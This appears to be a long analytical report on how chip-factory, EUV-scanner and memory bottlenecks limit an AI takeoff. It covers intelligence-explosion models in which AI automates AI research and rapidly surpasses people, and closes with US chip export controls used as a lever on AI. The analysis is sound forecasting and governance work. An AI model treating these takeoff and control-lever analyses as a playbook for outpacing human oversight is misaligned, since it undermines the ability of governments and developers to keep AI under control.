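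The engineer twice says ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a quarter and elsewhere says 65 a year. The yearly figure is right for 2026. The 14% baseline may also be too low. If chipmakers owned about 275 EUV scanners in early 2026 and ASML delivers 65, 85 and 110 in 2026, 2027 and 2028, the installed number will grow by about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028. Wafer capacity will grow more slowly if each wafer needs more exposures, but it could still grow faster than the engineer's 17 to 18% without any help from AI.

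### The case for an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the robot factories copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Finally, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* goes further and discusses the case for doubling times of a week.

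*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed calculation. It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Under these assumptions, the economy would double in roughly a year, or in well under two years if construction takes time. Today's economy reinvests much less, because extra factories would have no workers.

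By Binder's method, the economy could grow quickly even with a lot of friction. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could switch to that task.

Chip fabs take longer to build than most factories, and the effect of the delay is easy to estimate. Let r be the yearly growth rate if new capacity worked immediately, and L the years before it starts working. The long-run growth rate g then satisfies

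g = r × exp(−g × L)

because today's new capacity comes from the smaller economy of L years ago. Doubling every year means r = 0.69. With a delay of one year, the economy doubles every 1.6 years, which fits Binder's result. With the 31 months that an American fab would take at Taiwanese speed, it doubles every 2.2 years, and with the current 50 months every 2.8 years. Those times correspond to growth of 36% and 28% a year, still much faster than the Samsung engineer expects.

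The chip industry could exceed these rates for a while, since it is small enough to draw workers and machines from other industries. Its scarcest tools would then limit it, and averages over whole industries don't show those limits. Binder's tables date from 2017, but according to Patel, EUV entered mass production only around 2020, so the tables leave out the machine that may limit chipmaking most by 2030.

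Binder also expects a slow start. If AI that could do all human work arrived today, total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Investors would first bid up the prices of machinery and construction labour. The Samsung engineer's forecast covers roughly this early period, so both forecasts could be right about different years. But they disagree about robots, which the engineer thinks would add little.

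### How much of the delay is a choice?

TSMC could have more capacity today if it had invested earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that the company's capital spending was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT appeared. It rose by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion. Wei expects 2026's spending to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the new supply arriving in 2028 and 2029. If TSMC had made the same decision two years earlier, those chips would have arrived two years earlier. By comparison, better planning could take four to ten months off an American fab project.

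TSMC's caution made sense for TSMC. Most of a chipmaker's costs are for buildings and machines, which it must pay for whether or not customers come. When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and Wei said that spending it carelessly would be a "big disaster".

If TSMC builds too little, the cost falls mainly on cloud companies, which lose sales for lack of chips. Stratechery concludes that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk. In October 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's account of TSMC's earnings call, Wei said that TSMC didn't want to leave business to others. It was assessing sites in Texas and discussing the use of Musk's Terafab, on condition that TSMC ran it. That fits Stratechery's argument, though demand had also grown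 a lot since Stratechery made it.

In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital spending plan for the year to $60 billion to $64 billion, while its fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity, according to S&P Global (2026). In October it raised its sales forecast again but left the spending plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). At the midpoint of the plan, spending will rise by about 51%, compared with 44% for sales, so investment is roughly keeping pace.

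Money is no longer the only limit. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC said chipmaking tools were in short supply and that it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. TSMC also checks whether customers have the finances, data centres and power to use the chips they ask for, and has sent a team to the United States to do so.

Higher prices could persuade tool suppliers to take more risk. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of EUV scanners would add only 2.4% to the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity. But Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved. Customers can also take on part of the risk by paying for new capacity in advance, as Patel says Nvidia, Amazon and Google already do at TSMC.

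ASML has shown that early spending can shorten a later shortage. At the peak of the pandemic boom, it could meet only about half of demand, van Gerven reports. It then prepared extra capacity that it could switch on when needed, and it is using that capacity now. Extra capacity can be expensive when sales fall short, as in 2025, when ASML sold only about half as many low-NA machines as it had planned for.

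### What crash programmes achieved

With practice, American shipyards cut the typical time to build a Liberty ship, the standard cargo ship of the Second World War, from about 230 days for the first ones to about 40 by 1943. They welded together large prefabricated sections and built more than 2,700 ships to nearly the same design. ASML makes fewer than 100 EUV machines a year and keeps changing them, so it has less opportunity to learn by repetition. EUV machines also need Zeiss mirrors, which are harder to make than any part of a Liberty ship.

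TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is a closer comparison. The Japanese government subsidised it heavily, and crews worked around the clock. They finished the building in about 20 months, and volume production began about 32 months after construction started in April 2022, compared with about three and a half years for the first Arizona fab. But the Kumamoto fab makes older kinds of chips that don't need EUV machines, so the time saved may be smaller for a leading-edge fab.

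Both programmes cut build time by adding workers, standardising the work and paying for speed. Neither had to wait for a sole supplier to expand a process as slow as mirror polishing.

### Which jobs still need hands?

Robots would add little inside a running fab, where overhead vehicles already carry wafers between machines and people mainly maintain and repair equipment. The Samsung engineer thinks that even perfectly reliable humanoid robots would raise output there by less than 1%. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test robots for months before using them in production.

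Construction needs far more manual work. Exyte estimates 30 to 40 million hours for a large fab. If robots worked 20 hours a day at the speed of a person, about 4,800 of them could do 35 million hours of work in a year. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $144 million, under 1% of the price of a $20 billion fab.

Robots would save much more time than better planning. If they made construction and tool installation instant, and AI made design instant, an American fab would still need six months for an air permit, about a month for concrete to harden and four months for the first wafers. That adds up to 11 months instead of about 50, or 17 if the permit took a year. Real robots would take longer, because crews get in each other's way and each system needs testing before the next can start.

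The engineer sees little need for robots because people can learn entry-level technician jobs in eight to ten weeks. But a shortage of skilled installers delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab, so labour shortages can cause longer delays than the engineer assumes. Robots that could do this work would help most in places like Arizona, where few people have built a fab before.

Whether robots can do it soon is much less certain. In August 2026 Binder listed folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes among the tasks robots could do. A child-sized humanoid already sells for about $13,500. Binder argues that control, rather than hardware, has held robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remotely operated mechanical arms since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it.

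That argument is good for tasks that people already do through remote-controlled machines, but weaker for cleanroom work, where a technician may have to join gas pipes in a narrow space without leaving a leak or a particle of dust. A robot's ability to fold laundry is weak evidence of how soon robots will manage that. The engineer, relying largely on a robotics professor, considers capable humanoids extremely unlikely within ten years. Recent progress makes that look too pessimistic, but nobody has yet shown robots building even part of a leading-edge fab.

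Robots could help toolmakers assemble scanners and move mirrors between polishing and measurement, but the polishing passes would still have to be done one after another. Millions of robots would also need efficient leading-edge chips. Patel notes that those chips would come out of the supply for data centres, although most of the computing could be done there and the results sent to the robots over a network.

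### Could chipmakers avoid the EUV bottleneck?

Older fabs offer the quickest extra capacity. In Patel's interview, the host suggested making AI chips on 7-nanometre processes, which don't require EUV. The host guessed that the industry has about as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones, and that a 7-nanometre wafer holds half as much circuitry.

Patel replied that the loss would be much larger than half. Big models run on many chips at once, and data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second, between chips at about one, and between racks at about a tenth of one. Older, less dense chips require more of the slow transfers. As evidence, Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips at the speeds users want, a much larger gap than the difference in their arithmetic speeds suggests.

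But the comparison also supports the host's argument. Hopper and Blackwell are made with nearly the same manufacturing process, so most of that factor of 20 must come from better design and networking. A new chip for a 7-nanometre fab could copy some of those improvements, and Patel agrees that companies might make such chips if compute became valuable enough. But older fabs have other customers, and AI companies could take over their capacity only once. TSMC prefers to upgrade its older lines to 3 nanometres while it waits for new ones, which won't start mass production in Taiwan until the first half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan.

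Chipmakers could also go back to splitting the finest layers over several exposures on older scanners. If three or four older exposures replaced each of the 20 EUV exposures on a 3-nanometre wafer, the total would rise from about 70 to 110 or 130. At 1.5 days per layer, the wafer would spend two to three months longer in the fab. The exposures also have to line up with one another, which lowers the yield. Partly because of such difficulties, volume production of Intel's 10-nanometre process, which was designed to avoid EUV, slipped by about three years. Chipmakers would also still depend on ASML, whose older immersion scanners were scarce in 2026 too.

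Other companies are working on different machines. The dates in the table are their own goals.

| Option | How it works | Money | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint (Canon) | Presses a patterned mould into the resist, without projecting light through a mask | Canon promised a price one digit shorter than that of an EUV scanner | Launched in 2023; a machine went to a research consortium in Texas in 2024 |
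| Free-electron laser (xLight) | Uses a particle accelerator to make stronger EUV light for existing kinds of scanner | The US government agreed in 2025 to invest up to $150 million | First wafers planned for 2028 |
| X-ray lithography (Substrate) | Prints with X-rays from a particle accelerator | The company raised $100 million in 2025 | Chip production planned for 2028 |

Nanoimprint needs no EUV mirrors, but the mould touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage both. Memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones, so they tolerate this damage better than processors do. The free-electron laser would make each scanner faster, but the scanner would still need ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors. X-ray lithography would replace the scanner, so its makers have the most left to develop.

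A working prototype would still be years away from production. Patel says ASML had EUV working to some degree in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to bring it into mass production. On that schedule, a machine that prints its first wafers in 2028 would reach mass production between 2033 and 2035. Automated research could shorten the work, but engineers would still have to run hundreds of thousands of wafers to find rare faults. Canon has a head start in nanoimprint, so memory makers could adopt it earlier for some layers.

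AI chips could use ordinary memory, which is cheaper than HBM and already exists. This would take fewer memory wafers for the same storage, but the chips would run much more slowly. Patel estimates that an AI company could already cut the price of a model to between a fifth and a quarter of its current price by running it at half speed on existing chips, but says customers don't want slow models. They may accept them if fast models get much more expensive, especially for jobs that agents can do overnight.

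### Starting early and accepting waste

The first Covid-19 vaccines show that parallel work can save time. Companies had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, although vaccines normally take years to develop. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The final trials still took about four months, because researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

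Fab builders can do the same by putting up cleanrooms before they have customers. Downing reports that TSMC has filed plans for a possible $22.6 billion fab in Texas, with $14 billion of that for tools and equipment. The remaining $8.6 billion is mostly for the building and its systems. At a 10% annual cost of capital, keeping such a building empty would cost about $0.9 billion a year, or 1.4% of TSMC's 2026 spending. In return, the time from deciding to expand to starting production could fall from about 50 months to the 12 needed to install tools, if the tools were available.

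TSMC seems to be moving in this direction. Wallstreetcn reports that it had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026. TSMC also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months after the announcement. In Taiwan, permits, construction and tool installation usually take 31 months. TSMC probably prepared the site before announcing the fab or plans to overlap the stages much more than usual.

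Tools are harder to prepare in advance, because a scanner that sits unused for three years may be outdated by the time a fab needs it. Zeiss could instead stock finished mirrors, which would let ASML raise production without waiting months for new optics, but any change in the mirror design could make them useless.

Extra test wafers can also save time in yield learning. Suppose engineers have ten possible fixes for a fault and can test two in each cycle. They need three cycles on average to reach the right one, or 105 days if priority lots take 35 days each. Testing all ten at once takes one cycle. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, ten lots of 25 wafers cost $5 million, a small fraction of the cost of a fab. When the fab is full, the larger cost is displacing products that customers are waiting for.

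This works only when engineers can list the possible fixes in advance. If a second fault becomes visible only after they repair the first, they must wait for another cycle no matter how many wafers they run. Four faults, each hidden by the one before, would take at least 140 days at the same priority speed.

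## What do these delays imply for how fast AI progress can accelerate?

Slow chip production limits AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on new chips. AI systems get better partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better software, meaning training methods, data and the tools around a model, which can improve without new chips. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do the work of improving AI, and they disagree about how far a takeoff could go before chips ran short.

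### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides a takeoff into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software, which makes them better at writing software. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, then run on the resulting better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more fabs and more chips.

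| Loop | Delay per round, according to Forethought | Delay found in the earlier sections | Odds that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less to adjust an existing one | No factory involved | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 6 months from a finished layout on an existing process; years for a new process | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
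| Chip production | Years | 31 to 50 months for a new fab | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

Forethought counts a loop as accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, because more AI labour or compute is available. Estimates for software range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. In computer hardware, each doubling of research has produced roughly five doublings in calculations per dollar. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Forethought calls its odds very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict, which make up much of what this report calls permission time.

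Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would equal 12 years of progress at that pace. For its software figure, Forethought supposes that the first AI system as good as top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation for its training as a person needs to learn, then guesses that software could become another ten million times as efficient.

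The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest. If each round takes three years, even a strongly accelerating loop will look slow for most of a decade.

The weakest figure in the table is Forethought's "many months" for chip technology. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that improvements at ASML presumably take longer because they often require new fabs, and one of the authors agreed. According to the paper's appendix, fabs can often print a new chip design without delay, but ASML's customers can't use an improved EUV machine until someone has built and installed it.

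Forethought still expects the quick parts to set the pace. It argues that AI will speed these up first, that the resulting progress will shorten the longer delays, and that the slow parts contribute little to progress. The last argument holds for basic materials science but not for ASML, whose research Forethought lists alongside chip design as a main source of better chips. The chip technology loop is therefore better treated as two loops, one for new designs that takes about half a year and one for new manufacturing processes that takes several years. Forethought estimates that only about two of the six orders of magnitude of possible improvement are available within the current paradigm.

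### How other models handle slow factories

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, calculations per dollar, and dollars spent. The model includes physical delay as a lag between designing better hardware and using it.

A longer lag makes little difference at first. Suppose software improves threefold a year, hardware improves 1.35-fold and spending triples, so that effective compute grows about 12-fold. If AI then doubles the pace of software and hardware research while spending still triples, software improves ninefold and hardware 1.8-fold, and effective compute grows 49-fold. If the hardware speedup lags by a year, effective compute grows 36-fold in the first year, which leaves it about a month behind where it would be without the lag.

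But the lag applies only to better chips. Developers can triple their spending every year only if manufacturers make that many more chips, and in a shortage much of the extra money goes to higher prices. Slow factories probably hold back AI progress more by limiting how many chips developers can buy than by delaying better ones.

The model originally predicted that AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all human cognitive work, would arrive in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and software both grew faster than expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

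Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates AI automation together with the wider economy, represents physical delay as an extra cost that investors pay when they expand their stock of chips quickly. Economists call this an adjustment cost. In the textbook version, if growing by 10% a year makes each machine 5% more expensive, growing by 100% makes each one 50% more expensive. A higher adjustment cost makes investors spread their purchases over more years, so compute grows more slowly.

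Adjustment costs are an imperfect stand-in for delays, because a rich enough investor can always pay them. They can pay Zeiss to start more mirrors, but they can't buy a finished mirror today if nobody started polishing it six months ago. A model with only adjustment costs will therefore tend to overstate how quickly compute responds when AI suddenly becomes very valuable.

The AI Futures Model comes from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. It leaves out the automation of chip design and production. The model takes compute growth as given, so longer factory delays would appear as slower compute growth. In some simulations, AI systems go from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing people at nearly everything within months, and slower chip supply hardly matters. In others, the acceleration dies out and further progress has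 to wait for more compute.

Eli Lifland, one of the group, adjusts the model's forecasts by hand to account for the hardware it leaves out. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of AI fully automating coding, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because automated chip research and production could help. Chip production times support making the larger correction at three years. A new chip design could get through an existing fab within a year, but building a new fab would take longer. Builders working at Taiwanese speed could finish one within three years.

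### Did compute grow as forecast?

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, gives the most explicit figures. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This rate combines a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency with 1.65-fold yearly growth in production.

Physical delays limit how fast chip production can grow. Dean assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would double each year, then took off about a sixth because the products were getting harder to make. After 2027, Dean expected a shortage of logic wafers to cut production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. With that slowdown, the yearly output of compute would take 4.4 years to grow tenfold instead of 2.9.

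Compute has grown slightly faster than in Dean's forecast, where yearly output rises from 5 million H100 equivalents in 2024 to 25 million in 2026, or 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, a difference of 25% over two years. Dean's deduction for harder products seems to explain the gap. Packaging capacity has grown about 1.9-fold a year, close to Dean's figure before the deduction, and 1.9 times 1.35 is about 2.6, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

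Dean was further off about which part would run short. He thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely for three years, but by September 2026 TSMC was short of 3- and 2-nanometre capacity. The slowdown after 2027 may still come. The number of installed EUV scanners is expected to grow about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028, which matches Dean's figure for chip production. AI companies could increase their chip supply faster than that for a while by taking more wafers from phones.

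### Can software keep improving on the same chips?

Existing chips could run millions of automated researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models.

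Research also needs compute for experiments, and extra researchers can't supply that. Dean expected that at the end of 2027 a leading company would use only 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. The central dispute about takeoff is whether abundant labour can make up for scarce experiments.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function:

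Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight of compute. K, L and Y are scaled to equal 1 today. The number r measures how easily labour can replace compute. If r is zero or higher, adding labour can raise Y without limit, but if r is negative, the amount of compute limits Y however much labour is added.

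If a = 0.5 and r = −0.5, then 100 times as much labour makes L^r 0.1. The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and raising it to the power of −2 gives Y = 3.3. With unlimited labour, L^r falls to zero, the bracket is 0.5, and Y is 4. So a company's software would improve at most four times as fast as today, however many AI researchers it ran and however clever they were.

| Research labour compared with today | r = −0.5 | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 |
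|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The columns barely differ from one another at ten times as much labour. METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is consistent with all of them, so we can't tell from experience so far where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

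### How well can thinking replace compute?

Researchers at Epoch AI used an r of about −0.4, implied by a study of American factories, and concluded that an acceleration based on software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which discusses this argument, gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates of r. That range would cap the speed-up at between twofold and a hundredfold.

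Forethought doubts that any of these figures apply to AI research. Economists typically measure r where the ratio of labour to machines varies by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would multiply labour a thousandfold or more. By the formula, doubling labour raises output 1.37-fold if r is −0.5 and 1.41-fold if r is 0, so a small error in the data could make it impossible to tell whether output has a low ceiling or none.

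The factory studies also count workers without measuring how good they are. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the quality of researchers matters as well as their number. Economists also tend to find higher values of r over longer periods, probably because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of labour and machines. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in weeks.

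Forethought's most important objection is that when software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these runs grow as software and budgets improve. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, yet software progress hasn't slowed. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers and total compute both rose steeply in the same years and could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

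Forethought estimates that r is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the ceiling has little effect until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off between compute and staff directly, using data on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 (27 company-years in all). If companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), measures this response, and there is a ceiling only if it is below 1.

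The basic version of the estimate gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. A second version, which used the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, gave −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more compute.

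Both results rest on weak data. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and makes compute per employee rise with training compute almost by construction, so an elasticity close to zero is hard to avoid. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

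### What 2026 has added

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, still called the evidence on compute mixed. They agree that a takeoff through software alone looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way.

If compute doesn't limit progress, the remaining obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. In three areas of AI research, each doubling of research effort has produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast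 as today.

The third doubling in that series takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. The schedule therefore works only if AI systems can make most of the gains by adjusting existing models, or can greatly shorten training runs. Two of the three estimates also have ranges that extend well below one doubling, where progress would slow down. The estimates may be too high, because compute was growing rapidly in the years they cover.

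If compute stopped growing, research effort would stop growing too, while ideas kept getting harder to find. By the same averages, each doubling of software efficiency would then take about twice as long as the last. Only new chips could sustain software progress, so chip production would set the pace of software as well as hardware. If compute doubled every nine months, software efficiency would double about every six and a half months, somewhat slower than now.

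*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly forecasts that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow half as fast if compute grows half as fast. As a test, it compares models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families and finds that task length rises steadily with training compute. This supports the claim that compute matters when the software stays the same. The forecast also depends on software research slowing down when compute does, which the comparison can't show.

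Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes a different obstacle. In past models, enough weak researchers equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a chip can supply, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

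For a lasting acceleration, capability and efficiency must each more than double when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52), and a software explosion follows in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments. Adding a limit on experiments could only lower the 49%.

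The best evidence that thinking can replace compute is the 2.3-fold saving in computing time that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved on the TasteVal benchmark. In the production function, this saving raises the ceiling by the same factor, from 4 to about 9 if r is −0.5. If the saving kept doubling every three months, even a low ceiling would soon stop mattering. But TasteVal's experiments fit on a single H100, while the dispute is about experiments on thousands of chips.

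The evidence makes a ceiling as low as two to six times today's speed unlikely, both because the figures behind it come from factories and because AI systems are visibly getting better at saving compute. It doesn't rule out a ceiling of around 30 times today's speed, which a takeoff would reach only after a great deal of progress.

### Which takeoffs do the delays slow?

A software-driven takeoff would barely depend on chip factories while it lasted. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, with no new chips, AI could easily make more than three years' progress in one year and might make more than ten.

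The world's stock of chips would also grow almost fourfold over the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate, if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The fabs and scanners behind that growth are already running, under construction or on order, so those chips would arrive whether or not AI sped up chipmaking. With r at −0.5, a fourfold increase in research compute would raise the ceiling from 4 to about 16. AI could add to this growth mainly through new chip designs for existing fabs, which would take about six months to reach data centres.

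Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible, and factory delays affect them very differently. The delays would matter most in its "bumpy" scenario, where software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls until better and more numerous chips arrive. If new chip designs were good enough, they could end the stall within a year. If ending it required new fabs, it would last two and a half to four years, minus any time saved by starting construction beforehand. So if chipmakers and their suppliers are cautious about expanding in 2026 and 2027, they could prolong a pause around 2030.

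In the "gradual" scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are together not enough to accelerate AI progress, which speeds up only once AI and robots also expand chip production. The time needed to build factories would therefore limit this takeoff from the start. By the previous section's estimate, with fabs that take 31 to 50 months to build, even a fully automated economy that could otherwise double in a year would take 2.2 to 2.8 years to do so.

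In many takeoff models, every improvement feeds back at once, and capability can reach infinity at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) replaces this continuous feedback with rounds that each take some time. If the rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, capability never reaches infinity, however large the gains per round. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may multiply capability by more than the one before.

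Ord shows that the curve can reach infinity only if the rounds keep shrinking towards zero, and illustrates this with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round can take less than the six months that a finished design needs to become an installed chip, the speed doubles only four times in those four years, making computers 16 times as fast. From then on, it grows fourfold a year, which is still faster than compute grows today, but it never becomes infinite.

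The same objection applies to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. That is enough time for two rounds of building fabs at Taiwanese speed, or one at American speed. The simulation may describe the early years well, but actual growth has to fall below the simulated path once that path requires chips faster than fabs can supply them.

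Forethought's "rapid" scenario assumes that these delays shrink. In it, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI systems then redesign chipmaking so that the next rounds go quickly. How far a fab's schedule could shrink depends on robots as well as intelligence. Even if planning, construction and tool installation were instant, an American fab would still need about 11 months. Each round of the chip production loop would then take about a year, unless AI systems found a way to make chips without today's kind of fab or months of wafer processing.

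## Do slow factories make controls on chips more useful?

Governments can influence AI more easily through chips than through data, algorithms or researchers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the general argument for this approach, called compute governance. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it. Officials can also measure computing power, and a few companies dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

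Sastry and colleagues also call the supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that output responds little when demand or prices rise. Refusing to sell someone a chip achieves much more if a new factory would take four years to supply the same chip than if it could do so next month.

Governments have four main ways to control chips: they can limit sales of chips, limit sales of chipmaking machines and the parts and repairs those machines need, monitor fabs and data centres, or agree with one another on a cap on the compute that anyone may use. Current rules use the first three, mostly to keep China behind the United States. A cap would slow everyone who accepted it, and no international cap exists yet.

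### Which rules are in force?

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations the chip does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

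Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell such a chip to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as customers in the United States receive.

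The exporter also has to certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or use foundry capacity that could have made similar or better chips for American users. These conditions are needed only because factories are slow. If TSMC and the memory makers could expand within weeks, selling chips to China wouldn't reduce the supply for anyone else.

The conditions are hard to meet at the moment if taken literally. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, about half as much as Nvidia's Rubin chip. While American customers are waiting for Rubin chips because memory is scarce, almost any H200 sale could lengthen their wait. The number of H200s that reach China therefore depends a lot on how strictly BIS interprets its condition.

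Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre serving such customers on a large scale. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

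The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the US Senate that he believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

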